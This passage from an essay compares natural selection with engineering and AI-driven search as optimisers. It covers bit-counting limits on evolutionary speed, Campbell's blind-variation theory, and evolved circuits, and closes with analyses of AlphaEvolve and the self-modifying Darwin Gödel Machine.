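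Later writers tried to describe optimisation without starting from a list of outcomes. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defined an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if disturbed on the way. He treated the thing that optimises and the thing it works on as a single system, such as an engineer and her half-built wing, or a population of birds and its surroundings.

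This suggests testing a system by disturbing it and seeing whether it returns to its course. If a storm kills most of the long-winged birds but longer wings still save energy, long wings will become common again. If somebody bends the engineer's wing, she will straighten it. But the definition also fits very simple systems that few people would call optimisers, such as a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from many starting points. The definition by itself also doesn't provide a number for comparing the birds with the engineer.

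Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two processes that had both been called "optimisation". In selection, a process tries out many candidates and keeps the good ones, as a search program does. In control, a system acts on the one world it is in and cannot go back, as a guided missile does. The measure in bits suits selection better, because the chosen candidates can be compared with the rejected ones. Applying it to a missile requires imagining all the places where the missile might have landed. An engineer does both, first selecting a design and then building it.

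### How much can selection add in a generation?

Biologists were asking how fast selection works long before 2008. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that it would occur by chance. This definition is very close to Yudkowsky's formula.

The simplest limit comes from counting offspring. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used the example of parents who have 16 children. If the population stays the same size, on average only 2 of the 16 survive and have children themselves. Selection therefore picks at most one possibility in eight, which gives

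−log₂ (2/16) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits per generation.

With four children per pair, the limit is 1 bit. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly right for mammals. Many mammals have more than four young, but accidents kill fit and unfit alike, so not every death contributes to selection.

The same limit restricts how fast a useful gene can spread. With 16 children per pair, the carriers' share of the population can grow at most eightfold in a generation, and only if every carrier survives and all the deaths are among non-carriers. A review essay in Inference describes a population of 10,000 in which each individual has ten offspring, one of which survives to adulthood. A new mutation would need at least four generations to reach everyone, because the number of carriers can grow at most tenfold in each.

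All the traits under selection have to share these deaths. Suppose that one mutation gives an animal 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more. An animal with only the first will very often outbreed an animal with only the second, so the weaker mutation makes slow progress while the stronger one spreads.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had worked out the price of such a replacement in 1957. He found that the number of deaths it requires hardly depends on how strong the selection is. The reason is easiest to see in organisms that copy themselves without sex. Let p be the share of the population that carries the better gene, and let selection kill a small fraction s of the others in each generation. The deaths, as a share of the population, are then s(1 − p), and the carriers' share rises by about s × p × (1 − p). If we divide the deaths by the rise, s cancels and 1/p remains. Adding this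 up from the starting share p₀ to the whole population gives a total of

ln (1/p₀).

For a gene that starts in one individual out of 10,000 to replace its alternative, selection has to kill a total of 9.2 times as many individuals as are alive at any one time. These deaths may take a couple of hundred generations if selection is strong, or twenty thousand if it is weak. For animals with two copies of each gene, Haldane took 30 times the population as a typical figure. A species that could lose a tenth of each generation to selection would then complete one replacement every 300 generations.

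Dividing Haldane's figure for deaths, 9.2, by the natural logarithm of 2 converts it to 13.3 bits, which is also the base-2 logarithm of 10,000. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, Kimura had noticed that the cost of replacing a gene, counted in these deaths, exactly equals the information gained.

Kimura used a cost of 0.199 per generation, or about 0.29 bits. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago. He took this figure to represent the whole improvement in their organisation over that time.

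Here too the result depends on the default. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that selection between only two possibilities cannot create more than one bit. Kimura's formula gives 13.3 bits, about 13 times as much, if the winner started as one in 10,000. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things: Kimura in effect measured how rare the gene was at the beginning, whereas the 2025 study counts how many answers were possible.

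### What sex changes

Selection can only act on differences in fitness. The mathematician John Baez expressed this in *information geometry 16* as an equation in which the square of the rate at which a population learns information equals the variance of its fitness. If all the birds in a population are equally fit, the variance is zero and the population learns nothing, no matter how many of them die.

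The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex restores these differences in every generation and so lets selection work much faster. In his model, a genome is a row of G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. MacKay found that a population can gain up to roughly 1 bit per generation through mutation alone, but on the order of the square root of G bits with recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in their offspring.

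For example, in a large random population of genomes with 10,000 positions each, the average genome has 5,000 good positions, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 50. The upper half of the population averages about 40 more good positions than the whole, so removing the lower half raises the average to about 5,040.

Suppose the organisms copy themselves without mutation. After ten halvings, only the best 1 in 1,024 of the original genomes remain, with an average of about 5,170 good positions. Selection can't produce anything better than the best of the original genomes. If the organisms have sex and their genes mix freely, two good parents can have a child that is better than both. The spread narrows a little but does not disappear, so the average keeps rising by about 30 per generation and reaches roughly 5,300 after ten. Only about one random genome in a billion has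 that many good positions, which corresponds to 30 bits, compared with the 10 bits that ten halvings could supply without sex.

MacKay counted each good position as a bit, so an increase from 5,000 to 5,040 good positions is a gain of 40 bits by his count. On Yudkowsky's measure, the same increase raises the score only from 1 bit to a little over 2, because about one random genome in five has at least 5,040 good positions. In the example, sex still exceeds the simple limit over several generations, but by much less than MacKay's figures suggest.

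Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejected MacKay's result altogether. In 1995 he had derived the limit of log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per pair, and argued that it held with or without sexual reproduction. He measures information in the phenotype, meaning the body and behaviour that the genes produce. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. It also gains one bit if the spread of body weights narrows from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5.

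Worden's main objection is that genes' contributions to fitness multiply rather than add. Many chains of chemical reactions in a cell fail if a single enzyme is missing, just as a product is zero if any factor is zero. He also thinks good genes are much rarer than bad ones and take many generations to turn up.

Multiplication alone does not damage MacKay's argument. His model removes the less fit half of the population, so only the order of the individuals matters, and multiplying positive numbers gives the same order as adding their logarithms. The zeros are a more serious problem, since sex often breaks up combinations like the five-gene eye. MacKay's model is a fair approximation for traits like human height, where many genes each have a small effect, so which of the two is closer to the truth depends on the trait.

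From his limit, Worden expects the design of the human brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation, so in the last 2 million years it can have gained only a little compared with what the mammalian brain already contained. With a new generation every 20 years, the gain is at most 100,000 bits, or about 12.5 kilobytes. If this is right, a very small addition to the design made a very large difference to what our ancestors could do. Yudkowsky's argument for high returns on improvements to intelligence needs a result like this, but the estimate is only as reliable as Worden's limit.

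Other models also give mixed results. In *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025), random noise blurs the differences between offspring, and asexual populations always evolve faster than sexual ones. Watkins concludes instead, in *Precision of adaptation*, that sexual evolution can absorb much more information than asexual evolution, though a species can use this capacity only if its genes spread the information over many places in the genome.

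### The 25-megabyte genome

Yudkowsky's 2007 post also tried to calculate how much useful information a genome can hold. Copying errors constantly damage genes, and selection has to remove the damage as fast as it arises. Most deaths from selection therefore serve to preserve the information a species already has, and Yudkowsky thought there must be a limit to how much they can preserve.

Yudkowsky started from a rule that biologists sum up as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills an embryo disappears at once. A mutation that raises the risk of death by only 0.01% may spread to 10,000 animals before it kills one of them. He reasoned that removing either mutation takes about one death, so maintaining an unimportant gene takes as many deaths as maintaining an important one.

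For mammals he took an error rate of 1 in 100 million per base (one letter of DNA) in each generation. A genome with 100 million meaningful bases would then suffer about one harmful error per child, and he thought that a selection pressure of 1 bit could not keep up with more. Each base can hold 2 bits and there are 8 bits in a byte, so the limit was

100,000,000 × 2 ÷ 8 = 25,000,000 bytes,

or 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so nearly all of it would have to be junk. Yudkowsky said in the comments that the brain's core learning methods must also fit within this limit, although a brain may contain much more information once it has learned from experience.

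The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that genomes could exceed the limit if they had an error-correcting code. Engineers use such codes to protect messages of any length, adding extra information from which a computer can reconstruct damaged parts. Aaronson thought it unlikely that genomes had one, partly because a code that repaired every change would also stop useful mutations. If evolution had never found such codes, he thought, either computers could surpass billions of years of evolution more easily than one might think, or 25 megabytes was enough for almost anything.

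Yudkowsky checked the calculation with a small program in which each pair of parents had four children and only the fitter half of the children survived, but it did not produce the limit he expected. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. If the mutation rate fell to a tenth, a genome could hold a hundred times as much useful information, rather than the ten times as much that Yudkowsky's argument allowed.

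Yudkowsky had wrongly assumed that if each mutation causes one death, each death removes only one mutation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a page he wrote with others, explains that one death can remove many mutations. Sex leaves some animals with many more harmful mutations than others, and those animals are more likely to die.

If the average genome has M harmful mutations and mating is random, the less fit half of the population has about √M more of them than the fitter half. Removing the less fit half therefore lowers the average by roughly √M, and the population can withstand about √M new errors per genome in each generation. Now suppose that all 3 billion human bases mattered. There would be about 30 new errors per child, and the number of harmful mutations would settle at around 30², or 900. That is a tiny part of 3 billion, so in this model selection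 could maintain the entire genome. (The model assumes that selection removes exactly the least fit half every time, which is much too favourable.)

Yudkowsky added a note to the post withdrawing the 25-megabyte limit and telling readers to regard "only the math I tried to calculate myself" as having failed. He still accepted the biologist George Williams's older argument that most species reached some limit on complexity long ago, and he saw no reason to believe that a dog was more complex than a dinosaur. He also still thought that a gain of around 1 bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution. The later summary page presents that rate with less confidence, since the simulations did not seem to match it either. It suggests that Worden either made a mistake or relied on a further assumption.

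The summary page mentions in Yudkowsky's favour that the Human Genome Project found only about 25,000 protein-coding genes, which would easily fit into 25 megabytes. This is weak support, because much of the DNA that controls when and where genes are active lies outside them. The small number of genes is also compatible with a limit several times higher than his.

### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers both sexual and asexual populations. They imagine the same population evolving many times, with and without selection. Without selection, chance and mutation alone determine which genes become common. The more the results with selection differ from those without it, the more information selection has accumulated. For example, if selection reliably fixes ten particular bases that would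 otherwise be random, it has accumulated 20 bits.

They then limit the gain in each generation by the differences in fitness within the population:

gain in information ≤ k × N × C.

N is the size of the population, and C measures, in bits, how unequally its members reproduce. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. If exactly half the population reproduces, C is 1 bit. Early results had set the limit at about C. In a sexual population of 10,000, the new limit is 20,000 times as high.

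A population can come close to this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Without selection, a new gene in one member of a population of 100 has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone. If only its carriers reproduce, it spreads to everyone in one generation, and the population gains 6.6 bits of information from 6.6 bits of selection. If selection instead raises the gene's chances only slightly above 1%, the population gains much less information in total, but it may gain up to 100 bits for each bit of selection. Strong selection is wasteful because it also determines the path by which the gene spreads, and only the final result counts as information.

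Weak effects can add up across many genes. Hledík and his colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version, and each good version raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits of information about the trait as a whole, at a cost of only 0.0012 bits per generation. Each gene contributed less than a tenth of a bit, so the effect would be hard to see by looking at one gene. When they switched off recombination in a similar simulation with 10,000 genes, the population maintained less information for the same cost.

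They also applied the limit to people. With an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that would be 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 75 megabytes, a tenth of the most that the human genome could hold. They think our ancestors probably gained less. Some of the selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

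Researchers still don't know how much information a real genome can maintain. Hledík and colleagues note that less than 15% of the human genome shows detectable selection. That upper limit is several times the 100 million bases that Yudkowsky allowed, but it does not establish that all those bases are useful. The rest of the genome may also hold information, in many very weak biases toward one base over another.

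Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues for a different kind of limit, which applies to both learning and selection. Organisms cannot become more complex than the environment that selects them, because their information comes from that environment. An animal can gain information faster by learning than its genes can through selection, but on his account it can't gain more than its surroundings contain.

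Selection may have worked at about one bit per generation for most of its history, but nobody has shown that it had to, so the rate can't be treated as a law of nature and compared with an engineer's speed. Even a fixed rate would not settle the comparison. An engineer who finds the best of 1,000 wings in an afternoon scores about 10 bits, the same as a population that halves ten times, but the first figure measures selection among wings and the second measures selection among genomes. To compare them, we would need to know how rare good wings are among random genomes, which nobody knows.

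### Comparing birds with airliners

We can also compare what the two processes have produced. In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky used the example of the freely rotating wheel, which evolution had invented only three times in 3.85 billion years, as far as biologists knew. The example fits his argument about interdependent parts, but wheels are also of little use to animals without roads, which could help explain why they are rare.

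Flight makes a better test, since both evolution and engineers have worked on it extensively. AI Impacts, a research group studying the future of AI, has compared the energy use of flying animals and aircraft. The result depends heavily on the exact measure, as some round numbers show. The bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flies about 11,000 kilometres from Alaska to New Zealand without stopping. Suppose it weighs 0.4 kilograms on average during the flight and burns 250 grams of fat, which contain about 10 megajoules of energy. A large airliner might weigh 300 tonnes, carry 40 tonnes of passengers and luggage, and use 500 megajoules per kilometre.

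| Result per megajoule | Godwit | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,100 km | 0.002 km |
| Total weight × distance | 440 kg-km | 600 kg-km |
| Passengers and luggage × distance | 0 | 80 kg-km |

By distance alone, the bird is about half a million times better. If we account for weight, the airliner is slightly ahead, and if we count only what each carries for someone else, the bird scores zero. None of these measures is wrong, but someone who wants to prove that one designer is better can choose whichever measure supports that conclusion.

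The airliner also travels at about 900 kilometres an hour, while the godwit takes more than a week. Airlines burn extra fuel for speed because passengers will pay for it. Engineers who cared only about energy would build a much slower aircraft with long, thin wings, and some have. The godwit has to grow from an egg, find its own food, repair its injuries and raise chicks, all with the same body. An airliner needs factories, mechanics and runways, and the table omits the energy they use.

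A comparison of this kind is most informative about the two designers when both were working towards the same result. Selection has certainly favoured birds that reach New Zealand before their fat runs out, so the godwit's range is good evidence of what selection can do. Selection never favoured godwits for carrying luggage, so the godwit's zero in the last row is not evidence of whether selection could have produced a bird that carries it.

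## Is intelligent design itself a form of selection?

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about the ethics of machines, pointed out that steam engines led to more efficient steam engines, and later to petrol engines, jets and rockets, because engineers copied the designs that worked and dropped the ones that didn't. He thought that anything engineered evolves in this sense, with people deliberately doing the selecting. If he was right, evolution and intelligence differ only in degree, and Yudkowsky drew the contrast between them too sharply.

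A reader who commented on *My Naturalistic Awakening* argued that genetic engineering is, by definition, a type of evolution. The reader said that the definition in biology textbooks requires variation and selection in a population, but does not require the variation to be random or the selection to be unthinking. The reader also denied that blind forces had produced human beings, arguing that the agents whose choices shaped our species could see and plan.

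The point about the definition is correct, since natural selection can act on a deliberately edited wheat gene as well as on a copying error. But Yudkowsky's argument was about blind variation, and using the word "evolution" more broadly doesn't settle how much it matters that somebody predicts the effect of a change before making it. The point about our ancestors is weaker. People may think carefully about their own future children when choosing a partner, but hardly anyone chooses one to improve the design of the species.

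### Campbell's theory of creative thought

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) that thinking and evolution work in the same way. He held that every real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the selected ones. In evolution, these are mutation, survival and heredity. In a person solving a puzzle, they are the ideas that come to mind, a check on whether each one works, and memory.

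In Campbell's sense, a "blind" trial is no more likely to be right than any other trial in the series, and it does not correct the error in the trial before it. Blind trials need not be random. A radar dish that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind because the direction it points in does not depend on where the aircraft is. Campbell thought discovery had to work like this, because if a thinker's existing knowledge already pointed to the answer, the answer was to that extent not new.

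Campbell knew that people rarely act at random. An animal with eyes can avoid a cliff without first falling off it, and a person can reject a bad plan without carrying it out. He called such abilities shortcuts and argued that each contains knowledge that came originally from blind trials, as eyes came from mutation and selection. He also argued that each shortcut uses blind trials of its own at some level, and that these take less effort and carry less risk than the trials they replace.

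Campbell's theory already covers the "what if" experiments that people run in their heads, which Vinge thought gave them their advantage over natural selection. When an engineer imagines a wing and rejects it because her model predicts a stall, Campbell would say she produced a variation and the model eliminated it, as a crash would otherwise have done.

The theory has more difficulty with reasoning about a whole class of designs. Suppose that her aircraft weighs 10 tonnes and has to stay in the air at 60 metres per second. The lift on a wing is half the air density, times the speed squared, times the wing's area, times a lift coefficient that depends on its shape. If no wing that she can build has a coefficient above 2, the area must be at least

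98,100 ÷ (½ × 1.225 × 60² × 2) = 22 square metres,

where 98,100 is the aircraft's weight in newtons. This calculation excludes every smaller wing of any shape, including all those that nobody has thought of. In a population of birds, a wing that is too small has to grow on a bird before selection can remove it, and its removal does not prevent the next one.

The engineer can also learn why a design failed. If her first wing has an area of 20 square metres, she can use the formula to calculate that she must add at least 2. Her second trial then corrects the first, so it is not blind by Campbell's definition.

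Campbell could reply that the formula is a shortcut that people arrived at through generations of failed theories and crashed aircraft. That is a fair account of its history, but it does not make the engineer's use of it blind. The reply also risks making the theory true by definition, because if every idea that does better than chance is attributed to earlier knowledge, the remaining ideas will count as blind no matter how people think.

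It is still useful to ask how much a design depends on existing knowledge and how much on trial and error. An engineer designing an ordinary wing may know enough to exclude all but a few candidates, while chemists seeking a drug for a poorly understood disease may have to test thousands. This supports the view that the contrast is one of degree, but the difference can be enormous, since 20 bits of knowledge reduce a million tests to one.

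### When selection learns

Other researchers have instead argued that selection is a kind of learning. In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) described an organism as something that computes a function. The function's inputs are conditions such as heat, light or the presence of a sugar, and its output is a response, such as making an enzyme. Each combination of conditions has a best response, and the organism's performance depends on how often its response matches the best one across the conditions it meets.

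In Valiant's model, mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current function, and selection favours those that perform better. He called a class of functions evolvable if this process gets close to the best function without the required number of generations or population size exploding as the number of conditions the function may depend on grows. Some simple rules qualify, such as "respond if heat, light and sugar are all present", at least when each condition occurs half the time and independently of the others.

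Other rules that are easy to state do not qualify. Suppose there are 20 conditions, and the best response is to make the enzyme whenever an odd number of the conditions on some unknown list are present. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lists. If the conditions are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, an organism using any wrong list responds correctly exactly half the time. All the wrong lists therefore perform equally well, so selection cannot move gradually towards the right one.

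A learner that can examine individual cases has a much easier task. From each case it learns whether the number of listed conditions present was odd or even, which gives it one equation about the list. On average, a little over 20 random cases are enough to solve the equations. Selection acts only on an overall score, so it cannot use this method. In Valiant's model, evolution is therefore a restricted form of learning. Probably few biological problems look like this puzzle, but it shares its main difficulty with Yudkowsky's five-gene eye, where partial solutions bring no advantage.

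In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry were more optimistic about what selection can learn. Genes switch one another on and off in networks, and these networks influence which bodies a mutation can produce. They argued that selection can strengthen the links between genes that have worked well together, much as a neural network strengthens connections between units that are active together. The network can then produce combinations that succeeded in the past, and sometimes new combinations that follow the same pattern.

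If separate genes control the length of a bird's left and right wings, and a lengthening mutation of each kind occurs in one chick in 1,000, only one chick in a million will have both mutations and fly straight. If the same genes control both wings, a single mutation lengthens both, and one chick in 1,000 will have a longer pair. Earlier selection has changed what a mutation is likely to do, even though the mutation is still blind, in the sense that nothing predicted it would help.

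This does not require foresight. A learning system generalises from its past, and what it learns helps only if the future is similar. The same is true of the engineer, whose knowledge of air comes from past measurements. The argument also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that evolution improves animals while the process of improvement stays almost the same, because the way genes build bodies is part of that process. However, such a bias builds up only over many generations, while an engineer can draw a general lesson from one failed wing.

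### How should a mind spend 1,000 units?

If design and selection lie on one scale, a designer can choose a place on it. Yudkowsky illustrated this choice in *Creating Friendly AI* with a seed AI that has 1,000 units of computing power for improving itself. Each test of a proposed change uses 10 units. The AI can use the other 990 to think about a single change, or it can try more changes and think less about each. At the far end of the scale, it can try 100 changes without any thought.

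He did not give a solution, but it is easy to calculate how good the cheaper attempts would have to be. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that the single well-considered attempt succeeds half the time. The others match it when

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/n).

| Number of attempts | Thought per attempt | Success rate needed per attempt |
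|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 units | 50% |
| 10 | 90 units | 6.7% |
| 50 | 10 units | 1.4% |
| 100 | None | 0.7% |

Blind changes to a complicated program may well succeed less than 0.7% of the time, but it is much less obvious that an attempt with 90 units of thought would do worse than 6.7%. Such an attempt gets about an eleventh of the single attempt's thought, and needs a bit more than an eighth of its success rate for ten attempts to match it. Which approach is better depends on how quickly the returns on extra thought diminish. If the first 90 units find most of the good ideas, ten attempts are better. If a change makes sense only after 500 units, the AI should concentrate on one attempt.

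The assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal. Ten attempts by the same mind may rest on the same mistaken belief and fail together. If they always succeed or fail together, ten attempts with a 6.7% chance each have a 6.7% chance of producing any success, not 50%. But an AI that makes its attempts one after another can learn from the failures. The calculation also makes selection look less effective than it is, because it treats success as all or nothing, whereas selection can accumulate small improvements.

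Yudkowsky's answer depended on the resources needed to test a change. If a test takes 1 unit, the AI can make 1,000 blind attempts, and each needs a 0.07% chance of success. If a test takes 100 units, the AI can make ten attempts, and each needs a 6.7% chance. He reasoned that testing a change to a whole AI would take so many resources that the AI might as well think hard about the change first. Blind mutation made sense only for very small components, such as a function that sorts a list. He called directed evolution a tool of "infant AIs", although he noted that not everyone agreed.

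He also complained that many people revered blind evolution and thought random changes were more creative than intelligent ones. He granted that evolved programs could sometimes beat human ones, but only after millions or billions of mutations, and said nobody had ever asked people to make a billion attempts. He argued that a sufficiently fast AI would make a fair contest possible, because it could run an evolutionary tournament in which an intelligent mind had thought about every mutation.

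### What blind search had invented by 2000

People on the Extropians list could already cite results from blind search. Molloy's post *Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000) quoted the computer scientist John Koza and his colleagues on 24 cases in which genetic programming had matched human work. Genetic programming is a form of directed evolution that breeds computer programs, mainly by swapping random parts between programs that have scored well. Fifteen of the 24 results involved previously patented inventions. Six of those infringed the patents, and nine did the same job in a new way. One result also improved on a patent.

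Molloy concluded that "the Seed has been planted", meaning the seed AI that others on the list were still arguing about. The results support a weaker conclusion, that random variation combined with a good test can rediscover things that inventors found by thinking. But people chose each problem, supplied the components and wrote the test, and for the patented inventions they also knew that a solution existed. Koza's programs did not improve the method that bred them.

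Many of Koza's results were electrical circuits, which his group tested in a computer simulation before anyone built them. Selection can therefore also use a model of the world if somebody provides one. Koza's method differed from an engineer's in how it generated candidates, since nobody predicted the effect of swapping two parts.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported an experiment that used a real chip, which software could rewire, instead of a simulation. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He allowed it only 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to measure time. He bred a population of 50 wirings for about 5,000 generations, which required some 250,000 tests and took two to three weeks.

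The final circuit worked almost perfectly but was very hard to explain. A few of its cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They probably influenced their neighbours through some physical effect that designers of digital circuits try to exclude. An engineer would probably not have considered such a design, because engineers work with a simplified model in which cells affect each other only through wires.

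Thompson's circuit is good evidence that blind search can find solutions outside a designer's simplified model. However, the circuit became less reliable when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip or changed the temperature much, because selection had tested it in only one place and under one set of conditions. Keeping to the model rules out some clever solutions, but those that remain will usually work on every chip of the same type.

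### AlphaEvolve and informed mutation

By 2025, researchers could run something close to the tournament that Yudkowsky had imagined in 2001. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a Google DeepMind system in which large language models propose the mutations. A person provides a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any new version. The system then repeats a cycle:

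1. It picks a program from a database of earlier ones, along with several others as inspiration.
2. It gives these programs and their scores to a language model, which proposes a change.
3. It runs the changed program through the evaluator.
4. It stores the result in the database, which is organised to preserve variety as well as high scores.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this cycle as mimicking natural selection, but the mutations are not blind. They come from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing and code, which can also generate reasons why a change should help. In one example, the model proposed a larger network and a different training method for an image classifier, with reasons for both.

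AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, published by Volker Strassen in 1969, needs 49. (Methods with fewer multiplications existed, but people could not apply them repeatedly to larger grids, where the reduction builds up.) Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. At Google, it found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also sped up a component used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%.

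FunSearch, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve, used small language models, needed millions of proposals, and could handle only programs that took at most 20 minutes to test. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models and needs only thousands of proposals, so it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing each one. This fits Yudkowsky's reasoning that better thought goes together with tests that use more resources. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure the value of thought, though, because AlphaEvolve also receives more background information and can change much longer programs.

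Novikov and colleagues tested the system by removing one component at a time. On the matrix problem, it did worse with a single small language model than with its usual mixture of small and large ones. It also did worse without evolution, when the model had to start from the original program every time. Removing evolution also lowered the score on a geometry problem about packing spheres. Both the quality of the proposals and the accumulation of earlier successes therefore seem to matter.

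Yudkowsky expected intelligent systems to give up directed evolution for anything larger than a sorting function, but AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and still benefits from directed evolution. He could answer that the language models of 2025 were still immature by his standard. The AlphaEvolve ablations also did not test his main alternative, in which a single attempt gets nearly all the computing power.

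People also contribute much of the foresight, mainly through the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals, constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

### How much do the mutations add?

A final score does not show whether a system had a new idea or only adjusted an old one. To find out, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the records of 121 runs by four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, and each lasted 100 rounds of proposals.

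The most common change adjusted the numerical settings of an existing program. Changes to a program's basic structure were less common, but each one was more likely to raise the score. Most proposals did not lead to the winning program. On the mathematical tasks, the typical winning program was only six changes away from the starting program.

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines that the same lineage had already deleted. An engineer who remembered removing a part would not keep reinstalling it. In this respect, the models' proposals are more like copying errors, which can recur however often selection eliminates them.

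Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 moments when a run had set a new record and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. This suggests that the records did not depend entirely on lucky guesses, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a program can reach 76% of the record and still be worse than the program it was meant to improve.

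They also tested how much of the progress came from adjusting numerical settings. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept the structure fixed, and tuned the settings with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses it to choose the next test. With only 24 tests per program, this equalled or beat the full run's final result in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one comparison, tuning raised the score to 0.886, while the full run had reached only 0.521.

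The late stages of such runs can therefore use more tests than necessary, because a simple model of the settings can get the same results with fewer. The early stages, in which the program's structure changes, are harder to replace. The language model's knowledge probably contributes most there, because the tuning method can only adjust an existing structure.

### An agent that edits its own code

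AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs other than itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed directed evolution and self-enhancement as the two ways to improve an AI, and a second 2025 system, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), combines them. It builds on an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

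Their system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software. In each of 80 rounds, a separate language model examines records of an agent's failures and suggests one improvement. The agent makes the change to its own code, and the system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system chooses the parents of later agents.

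The system is more likely to pick agents that score well and have few working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets 0.047. The system then divides each weight by one plus the agent's number of working children. If the better agent already has nine, its weight falls to 0.05, and the system will pick the weaker agent almost as often if that agent has none.

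Natural selection has no such archive. The heavier shoulder bone that would become useful only after a second mutation disappears from a population of birds, but the archive keeps a poor agent in case its descendants do better. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a child scored worse than its parent and still had better descendants. Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and the agents' ability to improve themselves, one at a time, to measure the value of each.

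| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot are sets of programming tasks. The third row is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. With an improver that never changed, the agents still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. Self-improvement added the other 11, so most of the progress did not depend on it.

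SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that an OpenAI audit found leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems audited had tests that reject correct solutions. The agents in the table all faced the same flaws, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores. On Polyglot, the gap between the full system and the version with a fixed improver is only five tasks out of 50, although the full system did about as well when Zhang and colleagues ran it three times.

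The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. On SWE-bench, the final agent raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the agent evolved for that test raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the changes may therefore have been specific to the model used during the search.

Although a language model produced every change, only about half of the new agents could still edit code. The process relied heavily on trial and error, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The language model and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed, so the agent had no control over most of what made it intelligent.

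Later systems have altered some of these fixed parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, not just by the agent's own performance. It can therefore deliberately choose a parent that scores poorly but tends to have good descendants, whereas the original system kept such agents only as a precaution. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another successor, also lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

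## Why was selection thought unable to preserve a goal?

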